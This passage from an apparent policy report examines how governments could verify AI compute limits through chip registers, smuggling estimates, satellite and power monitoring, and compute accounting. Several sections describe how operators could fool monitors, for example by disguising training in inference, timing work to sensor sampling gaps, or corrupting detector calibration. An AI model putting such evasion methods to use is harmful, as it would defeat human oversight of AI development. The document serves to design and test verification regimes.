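Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from chip makers' revenue rather than from an inventory. It converts the revenue into chips and divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For Microsoft, for example, it starts with analysts' estimate that the company accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, then compares this with Microsoft's capital spending. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. It had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. A register of serial numbers should catch such an error, because the same chip would appear twice.

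Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million would have been with server builders, in transit or awaiting installation. An inventory that counted chips only after they were switched on would omit them.

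Location is harder still to establish from public sources. The catalogued 15% comes to about 3 million H100-equivalents, although the catalogue was meant to cover only large, visible facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) searched more broadly, collecting public data on more than 500 systems, and captured an estimated 10–20% of all existing AI supercomputers. These low percentages show that outsiders could verify little without owners' cooperation. Governments could do much better by requiring owners to declare their sites.

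An organisation-wide budget applies to whoever uses a chip, so the inventory also has to record rentals and their dates. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller providers and rents it out to its own customers. One chip can therefore have an owner, an intermediary and a user, and the user may change from week to week.

### How many chips have already gone astray

Smuggling to China is the best available evidence of how many chips can escape a control system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and a third of China's total compute.

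Epoch AI reached its estimate by combining two calculations. The first adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each is likely to sell, giving about 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the diversion, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates were just as broad. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cited press reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024.

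One case shows how an inventory could expose missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 or so equal roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. But comparing purchases with a physical count identified a specific company and quantity to investigate.

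Comparing two countries' trade records can also reveal a gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The discrepancy is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade data cannot identify the chips or their current owners.

Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are, since selling them is legal within China and dealers advertise them. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them along with its other chips. Other governments would struggle to check the declaration, because any total from 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips would fit Epoch AI's estimate.

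### Searching for sites that nobody declared

When a chip is missing from every list, inspectors have to find the building that contains it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this becomes harder as the facility gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling | Electricity use | How detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | Very large, constant load | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
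| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for so small a building | Visible to the utility, but similar to some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Mostly detectable if nobody conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Similar to cold stores and supermarkets | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Similar to millions of commercial customers | No distinctive outward sign |

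Cooling is the most useful visual clue. A 10 MW site has large cooling towers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW and normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The chips and supporting equipment for a 10 MW site fit into about 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers beside a building that small look out of place. A 1 MW site can use standard air-cooled chillers, so its cooling does not stand out.

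Electricity records offer separate evidence, since a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. But many other businesses do too, including cryptocurrency mines, of which US authorities have identified 137 with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, and its records would not show an operator that uses its own generators. Combining electricity records with overhead images helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power.

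Other methods have narrower uses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can refuse them entry to its airspace. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm an underground facility if inspectors already know roughly where to put them. Network surveillance reveals little about training, because most of the distinctive traffic stays inside the data centre.

The evidence for a boundary near 10 MW is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish how well the classifier works on small facilities, because one that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing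 between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The success rate on real data centres also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag, which matters when searching an entire country.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might find smaller sites. They also say that inspectors cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them. Production figures then set the only firm limit on a hidden cluster's size, since it cannot contain more chips than are missing from the records. With about a million H100-equivalents missing, that limit is very loose, because a cluster of that size at 40% utilisation would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three days.

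In the 10^26 FLOP example, 29,000 H100s running for 100 days would need around 29 MW and would probably be visible from above. If the operator took a year, it would need only about 8,000 H100s and 8 MW, just below the boundary. It could also divide the 29,000 chips among thirty buildings of about 1 MW each. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a facility with the same power capacity will support more training as operators replace their hardware.

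### What a 1% omission could support

Suppose inspectors have listed 99% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The missing 1% is 202,000. If the missing chips are H100s and achieve 40% utilisation, they could support seven runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days:

202,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 7

Over a year the chips could complete about 25 training runs, assuming whoever holds them can bring them together in groups of 29,000 with fast enough connections.

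If the error is 202,000 physical chips, the answer depends on their type. That many A100s, which are older, could support two such runs at a time, while the same number of newer TPUv7s could support sixteen. A register should therefore report how much computing capacity is missing as well as how many chips are missing.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would have an error of about this size. It would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, according to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), leaving 1.5% outside them. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the stock was about 303,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten of the example runs at once. The 98.5% figure comes from a scenario and does not describe an existing system. Plan A also extends to 2040, and 1.5% of a larger stock would be more chips. By Epoch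 AI's central estimate, smuggling alone has already diverted about twice that share.

### Which omissions matter to each rule

Uncounted chips can undermine a per-run rule if one operator can combine them in a single training run. An inspector enforcing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per run can usually ignore an isolated cluster of 2,000 H100s, because it would need about four years to reach the threshold. But if the rule is a budget for the organisation's total compute, the inspector has to count everything the cluster computes.

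But a per-run rule can require at least as complete a list of chips as a budget does. Suppose an inspector misses 1% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That undercount may be small enough to accept under a budget, but if the missing 17,400 are in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, prohibited under the per-run rule, in about 166 days.

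Errors about who uses a chip matter mainly when enforcing a budget for an organisation's total compute. If a cloud provider lists a chip but names the wrong customer, an inspector who samples all listed chips can still find a prohibited run on it. Under a budget, the same mistake counts the compute toward the wrong organisation's total, so a developer could exceed its limit without the excess appearing in its own total.

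As the stock grows, chips that were missed earlier also affect the two rules differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all computing capacity even if chips lasted forever. If that growth continued and governments tracked every new chip, the chips missing today would soon be a small share of the total, which would reduce the error in a budget that grew with the stock. It would not reduce the problem for a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because 202,000 missing H100s could still carry out seven runs at a time until they failed.

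Most of these schemes deliberately leave out consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude it from their analysis, and so does Plan A's tracking system. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of that approach, argues that even a government able to enlist 5–10% of the world's computers could not do so secretly. Plan A treats the exemption as safe only while production stays near current levels. If production were on course to reach about twice those levels, governments might have to limit sales or require chips that cannot be used for AI training.

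The lower the threshold, the fewer chips inspectors can safely miss under the per-run rule. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, a run needs only 290 H100s for 100 days. A cluster that size draws about 0.3 MW, well below anything Clymer's classifier found. At that threshold, inspectors would need a list of chips nearly as complete as the one a budget requires, and they could not rely on satellites to find the chips they had missed.

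## Measuring chip use and matching it to jobs

A complete list of chips shows how much an organisation could compute. To find out how much it did compute, and for what purpose, an inspector has to measure how much the chips were used and compare that with the jobs the organisation declared.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald give the basic formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

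Ten thousand H100s active for 30 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 10^25 FLOP. The number of chips comes from the inventory, and their peak speed from the manufacturer's specification. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring active time with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. They expect many methods to work, because chip-hours are a coarse measure and the industry already uses them for billing.

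Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of job, hardware and software. If an inspector knew only that the 10,000 chips had run at between 20% and 50% utilisation, the total could be anything from 5.2 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold.

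An operator's own logs may not be enough to establish how much computation a job used, because monitoring software often uses "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip is busy at all. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s where jobs on 136 to 256 chips had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4%. In informal benchmark runs on the same cluster, training a model the size of GPT-3 reached only 36–41% of the chips' peak speed. These were different jobs, but an inspector who used 98.4% in the formula could overstate the FLOP by a factor of about 2.5.

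Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the benchmark percentages use the 8-bit peak. The same runs would appear to reach 71–82% of the 16-bit peak, which is 10^15 FLOP per second. An inspector therefore has to know a job's precision as well as its duration.

Even an exact count of operations would be ambiguous, because it could include or exclude repeated operations. Model FLOP are the operations that a training calculation requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips perform, including repeats. Training first passes data forward through the model and then works backward to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and recomputing these is often more efficient than storing and fetching them. The usual approximation for model FLOP is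 6 × parameters × tokens, with 2 of the 6 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the 6 to 8, so the chips perform a third more operations than the calculation requires.

Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^25 model FLOP, and its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of recomputation. An inspector who ignored recomputation would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, although the operator had hidden nothing. If the inspector instead allowed every run 1.5 times its declared FLOP, an operator that needed only 1.1 times could hide 4 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work in a run of the same size.

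### Three methods of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare what the chips did with what the declared jobs account for. The methods differ mainly in how they handle utilisation.

The simplest is to count active chip-hours and assume that every declared job ran efficiently. The inspector verifies the model FLOP of each job and converts them into the chip-hours that an efficient operator would have needed:

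chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

The inspector sets the assumed utilisation high, so that an operator cannot gain hidden compute by being more efficient than expected. This can make honest operators look as if they have unexplained compute. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s was active for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and its declared jobs used all of that time at 30% utilisation. Those jobs would total 2.6 × 10^25 model FLOP. An inspector who assumed 40% would calculate that they needed only 18 million chip-hours, leaving 6 million that could have been used for a secret run of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming 30% would remove this false gap, but it would also hide a real one if an operator had achieved 40% and used the spare 6 million chip-hours for something else.

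To narrow this error, the inspector can estimate utilisation from similar jobs on similar clusters or from a theoretical model. Inspectors could also help a less skilled operator reach the assumed efficiency. The operator would save on electricity, so it could perhaps pay for this help. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly achieve around 50% utilisation, so the room for improvement is limited.

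The inspector can also estimate a chip's operations from its electricity use, by measuring its power draw over time and multiplying the energy by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. Measuring the energy is fairly simple, but the conversion rate varies with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the temperature and the clock speed. When a chip runs faster, its power draw rises more steeply than its output. Baker and colleagues think engineers could model these effects with small errors for any given type of job. Without knowing the job, the inspector may get only several possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was answering requests.

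An operator could exploit readings that fit more than one job. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, and the readings from another fit either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator could run job B on the first server and job A on the second, but claim the reverse. It would then account for only 200 of the 400 FLOP it performed. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting any set of claims in which the operator could have done more of both jobs by swapping which server ran which job.

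Measuring power gives hardware FLOP, which counts repeated calculations, so the inspector also has to set a limit on recomputation. Forbidding it entirely would make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no recomputation.

The remaining method counts active chip-hours instead of operations. Each type of job has a physical signature, such as a pattern of power draw or data traffic over time, and inspectors accept the chip-hours whose signature matches a verified job. To learn the signatures, inspectors could run the declared jobs on similar chips that they trust, or the operator could calculate the expected signatures. The method can err because an operator might find a way to complete a job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same signature for the full period, which would leave capacity for other work.

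The methods need different equipment. A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but inspectors then have to subtract the power used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and each subtraction adds error. Server-level meters are enough to count chip-hours. To measure individual chips precisely, engineers might have to redesign the servers and insert a sensor between each chip and its power supply. At every level, inspectors would also need to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

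### How accurate the power readings are

Nvidia's chips already contain power sensors. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared the sensors in more than 70 chips, including ten H100s and ten A100s, with external measurements. They found an error of about ±5%, rather than the ±5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation. On a chip that can draw 700 watts, this is an error of roughly 30 watts.

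They also found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 sample power during only 25% of the running time. In one test, an A100 ran the same short program four times and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Most of this variation should average out over a job that lasts weeks, unless the job's power use rises and falls in step with the sampling. An operator that knew when the sensor samples could in principle schedule heavy work for the gaps. Better measurement practice reduced the error in measured energy by 35% on average.

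Nvidia's built-in sensors are also slow, producing a new value only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring device. An inspector who relies on the built-in sensors has to trust both the chip and its software, which the operator controls. This is why Baker and colleagues prefer external sensors in tamper-evident cases.

An inspector also needs to know what the power draw should have been. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) tested how well a power model could reproduce the power draw of inference on A100s and H100s. The median error in energy was below 5% for most settings with dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The test was meant to help engineers plan data centres, so it did not include an operator trying to deceive anyone.

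### Recognising training from its power draw

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring wrongly identifies other workloads as training. Later work has begun to measure this.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of signature matching on one Nvidia H200. He clamped a current probe around the chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unlike them. The test included five ways to disguise training, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once.

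The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. An inspector looking for a single large run could ignore isolated alarms and wait for thousands of chips to raise them together. But a real experiment may use only one chip, so an inspector adding up an organisation's research compute would have to estimate how many of the isolated alarms were false and correct the total.

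The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But when he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no additional alarms. A test with openly run training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged training of that kind. An operator that can influence the recording session can therefore keep the monitor from detecting some hidden training, without any visible sign.

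Other researchers have trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Kimpson reports that two earlier studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, respectively. When training was disguised in some ways the classifiers had not seen, detection fell as low as 48% and 43%, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with a second test. Kimpson's detector did better against unfamiliar disguises, but he used one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

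A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how to detect a large training run from the regular rise and fall in its power use. About once a second, all the chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. This cycle speeds up and slows down as hardware overheats or networks become congested, so the method is adapted from one used in sonar to track a tone whose frequency changes.

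In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The most effective version of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day inspectors would still catch at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, using it also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

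This strongly supports the view that detection is the less demanding task, because the inspector needs neither logs nor a count of operations. However, the simulated training run used 90% of the power available for AI work. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s would use only about a tenth of one of the largest data centres, and Kimpson and colleagues treat small training runs in the background as normal activity. All their power data came from a model, not a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar beat in its power use can trigger the alarm. A beat shows that training is happening but not how many FLOP it uses, so an inspector enforcing a budget would still need one of the accounting methods.

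### Matching use to declared jobs

To account for an organisation's compute, inspectors have to connect these measurements to individual jobs. Proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart suggest roughly this procedure:

1. The operator keeps a register of jobs, with the chips and hours each one used, and saves the code, the data and intermediate results.
2. The inspector compares the metered chip-hours with the register. Hours that no job claims are unaccounted compute.
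3. For each job, the inspector calculates the model FLOP and checks whether they justify the chip-hours claimed.
4. If the rule treats training and serving differently, the inspector assigns each job to a class.
5. The inspector re-runs parts of some jobs, chosen at random, to confirm that they took place as declared.

Suppose that in the cluster with 24 million chip-hours, declared training accounts for 5 million, serving for 11 million and experiments for 7 million, leaving 1 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could have supplied 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a prohibited run of 10^25. The inspector needs only the 24 million total to check a total-use budget, but the result for a training-only budget depends on whether the 11 million hours attributed to serving were actually used for it.

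To re-run part of a training run, the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the operator saved during training, and repeats the training between them. For inference, the inspector repeats a random sample of requests. Scientific simulations can also have checkpoints, so a similar test may work for some non-AI jobs.

The sample can be small. If 5% of the declared chip-hours are false and the inspector samples in proportion to chip-hours, 59 re-runs give a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. The number of re-runs needed does not depend on the number of jobs, but the operator has to keep records for every job, as with Shavit's snapshots. Re-running a false segment must also reliably show that its record is false.

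Baker and colleagues list several ways an operator might deceive inspectors about its training runs. It could join pieces of different runs and present them as one. Only the few points where the pieces meet would look wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them, so inspectors would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. The operator could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file. Inspectors can check that the code has the normal structure of training, and that each checkpoint shows traces of the data the model had just seen. Requiring the data to be in random order would defeat several attacks, but this does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

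Compute accounting gives the operator another reason to cheat, because overstating the compute used by one job can conceal another. An operator could declare the same job several times, declare code containing calculations its chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less compute. Inspectors can search for duplicates and ask for the intermediate results of inference. Baker and colleagues consider the superfluous calculations the hardest to detect.

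Even a perfect re-run shows only that a job produced a certain output, not whether that output went to a customer or became training data. A training-only budget therefore needs evidence from outside the data centre, such as customer records.

The re-runs also need a cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", partly because the operator would have to bring its most confidential models and data there. Small random differences between chips also complicate the comparison. Baker and colleagues think operators could control these differences with little overhead for inference, and in some training experiments the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

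### Audits of cloud providers

In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald proposed a much simpler check, "compute provisioning audits", which would establish how much compute a cloud provider had supplied to each customer. They think US authorities could introduce these audits within about a year. The government might, for example, let a foreign provider buy American chips only if it sold no more than a certain number of FLOP to customers outside the United States.

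The provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records, apply the basic formula to each customer's jobs, and compare the sum with the chip-hours it had billed. It would report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the rule could cover only customers that use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of data collection as highly feasible.

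If the provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a default value or infer the FLOP from power consumption. With a default value, the reported FLOP are the chip-hours multiplied by a constant, so they don't show how efficiently the customer used the chips. A limit in chip-hours would achieve the same with less calculation. Comparing the sum across jobs with the bills can reveal a missing job but not a wrong utilisation figure.

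The proposal rates the audits as only moderately effective. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The provider also does the calculation itself, so an auditor who sees only its summary has to trust the provider. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although Congress was considering a bill that would allow such regulation.

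Of the measures governments could introduce quickly, these audits come closest to providing a usable count for an organisation-wide compute budget. They would show an inspector how many chip-hours a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents. They would not separate training from serving, and they would miss the chips a company owns, because it isn't billed for using them.

### Small clusters with poor records

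Universities and small companies may not have the records to do even this much. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined the logs of a shared cluster to see whether they could be used to advise users on running language models. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, recorded how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model the job ran, at what precision or how fast. Only 903 of 500,000 jobs could be identified as similar to vLLM, a common program for running language models. The job scripts might have revealed more, but the researchers avoided them for privacy reasons.

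*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), a study of another academic cluster, had the same problem. It sorted jobs into training, serving, batch inference and "others" by searching the job descriptions for keywords. This is adequate for a study of energy use, but someone who wanted to hide training could describe the job differently.

At such sites, an inspector can usually establish how many chip-hours were used, but not how many FLOP were performed or for what purpose. That may be enough for a per-run threshold, because a cluster of a thousand H100s is too small to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, whatever its logs contain. For a total-use budget, the inspector could count the highest plausible amount against the budget, which would give the organisation a reason to keep better records. For a training-only budget, the inspector would similarly need to count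 every job as research unless the organisation can show otherwise.

### Most jobs are small, but a few use most of the chip-time

Inspectors' workload depends on the number of jobs. According to *BootSeer* (2025), users of one company cluster submitted more than 28,000 jobs in a week. At that rate, the cluster would receive about 1.5 million jobs a year.

Most of these jobs are probably minor. The most detailed public example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters, although the data are from 2023. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work on two of them, which together had 4,704 A100 chips. The median job took two minutes. On one cluster, Kalos, pre-training made up a small fraction of the jobs but used nearly all the chip-time. Konishi and colleagues found a similar though less extreme pattern on SAKURAONE, where a single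 project adapted two existing language models for medical use between December 2024 and March 2025.

| Cluster | Group of jobs | Share of jobs | Share of chip-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos (2,416 A100s, 2023) | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos | Evaluation of models | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| SAKURAONE (800 H100s, 2024–25) | Jobs on at least 136 chips | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE | Jobs on 8 chips or fewer | 76.9% | 1.8% |

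Konishi and colleagues cite a study of two large Meta clusters, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), as another example of this imbalance. The cluster in *OmniPilot* is an exception, as jobs on a single H100 or A100 accounted for 81% of demand there.

This imbalance suggests that inspectors could limit their checks to the largest jobs. Kalos ran about 20,000 jobs on its AI chips in six months, and the 3.2% that were pre-training, about 640 jobs, used 94% of the chip-time. Large jobs are also easier to account for because they keep their chips busy. On SAKURAONE, jobs on 8 or 16 chips spent about 70% of their time with the chips less than 20% busy. An inspector who assumed efficient use couldn't explain most of those hours, but they hardly affect the total on a cluster where large jobs use most of the chip-time.

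For a total-use budget, this shortcut works well, because the meters already include the small jobs in the total.

Leaving small jobs unchecked is riskier for a per-run threshold, because one training run can appear in the records as many jobs. Long runs stop when hardware fails and then restart, and an operator could also declare a prohibited run as a collection of small, unrelated jobs. In Kalos, jobs on fewer than 256 chips took up just under 4% of the chip-time. If the share were the same across OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the unchecked 4% could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, enough for about nine runs of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would at least have to sample the small jobs and check whether chips assigned to different jobs were exchanging data.

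A training-only budget benefits least because the small jobs include many of the experiments it is meant to limit. The share of small jobs can also change quickly. As the SAKURAONE project moved from pre-training to fine-tuning, the work shifted from large jobs to medium-sized ones. Serving is also a problem because a company usually runs many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. The Shanghai figures exclude serving, which took place on a separate cluster. None of these studies describes a developer that uses half its compute to serve customers, so the proportions at OpenAI or Anthropic could be very different.

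### What counts towards a training run

Once inspectors have measured the jobs, somebody still has to decide which of them belong to a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for laws that set thresholds on the cost or compute of developing a model:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on the project.
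2. Leave out what others spent on models and data that are freely available.
3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

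The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that would count only the training that leads directly to the final model. They would exclude recomputation and discarded branches, meaning versions of the model that the developer trained and then abandoned. Casper and colleagues disagree because developers could then move much of their work into the exempt categories. A developer that trains several versions and keeps the best has used the others to make its choice, even though none of their weights end up in the product.

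Whether recomputation is counted can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A run of 8 × 10^24 model FLOP that repeats every forward pass takes about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP on the hardware, so it would exceed a threshold of 10^25 under the rule proposed by Casper and colleagues but not under the Forum's. The advantage of the Forum's rule is that two developers who train identical models on identical data get the same count regardless of how their software manages memory.

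A rule that counted only completed jobs would miss most of the compute used on SAKURAONE and in the Shanghai clusters. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the chip-time and failed jobs took up 0.3%. In the Shanghai clusters, completed jobs used only 20–30% of the chip-time. A cancelled job can still produce the final model. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous maximum length for a run and stop it once the model no longer improves.

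A count of a model's training compute can also miss what was used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The model had learned partly from the outputs of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1. The EU's cumulative count includes compute used to generate synthetic data, but to apply it, an inspector has to trace the data back to the jobs that produced it.

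The exemptions in these rules create loopholes. A developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it as a free resource, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. A developer could also describe ordinary improvements as safety work. They would require a written justification that an auditor can examine, but accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research, because a technique that a company develops today may contribute to every model it trains later.

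A total-use budget avoids most of these questions. A failed run, a discarded branch and a batch of synthetic data all use chip-hours, and the inspector counts each hour once without assigning it to a model. The budget still needs a rule on training data that a developer buys from other companies. A training-only budget also avoids dividing research among models, but inspectors still have to tell synthetic data generation apart from serving and decide whether to exempt safety work.

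A per-run threshold avoids these questions only if it counts the final run alone, which leaves open the loopholes that Casper and colleagues describe. If it counts everything that contributed to a model, inspectors must trace each experiment and dataset to the models that benefited from it. When one experiment contributes to three models, inspectors must also decide whether to divide its compute among the three or count it in full each time.

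## How much error each limit can tolerate

No inventory lists every chip and no meter is exact, so an inspector always ends up with some compute that the declared jobs do not explain. This unaccounted compute has two parts:

unaccounted compute = hidden capacity + measurement error on known capacity

Hidden capacity is the work that chips missing from the inventory could have done during the period. Measurement error is how much the inspector may have underestimated the work the listed chips did, or overestimated the work the declared jobs needed. To be sure of compliance, the inspector has to assume that the operator used both amounts in full to break the rule.

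### The two conditions

Under a per-run threshold, an inspector can try to show that no prohibited run took place by subtracting the declared jobs from the organisation's total. This works only if:

unaccounted compute < run threshold

Under a budget, the inspector wants to know whether an organisation that appears to be at its ceiling has really exceeded it. The condition is then:

unaccounted compute < smallest overrun that matters

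How large an overrun matters is for governments to decide. Suppose they would accept 5%, and that the organisation has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents running all year at 40% utilisation:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP is 0.8% of this total. If the inspector's figures could be wrong by 5%, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP could go unaccounted for, enough for six such runs. The record is just good enough to enforce the budget, but it would have to be more than six times as precise to rule out a single run by subtraction. Ordinary variation can exceed 0.8%: according to Baker and colleagues, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

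The precision that subtraction requires depends on the size of the organisation:

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation | A 10^25 run as a share | A 10^26 run as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.26 × 10^26 | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 × 10^28 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 20.2 million (the world stock) | 2.5 × 10^29 | 0.004% | 0.04% |

For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a budget with a 5% margin, the two conditions are equally strict for an organisation with about 159,000 H100-equivalents. Subtraction can tolerate more error than the budget only in organisations smaller than this. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was eleven times that size.

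An organisation can make a compute budget easier to verify by staying below it. If it uses 95% of the budget, an inspector can confirm compliance despite a 5% error. The organisation can't do the same under a per-run threshold, because keeping its declared runs small doesn't reduce the compute available for an undeclared run.

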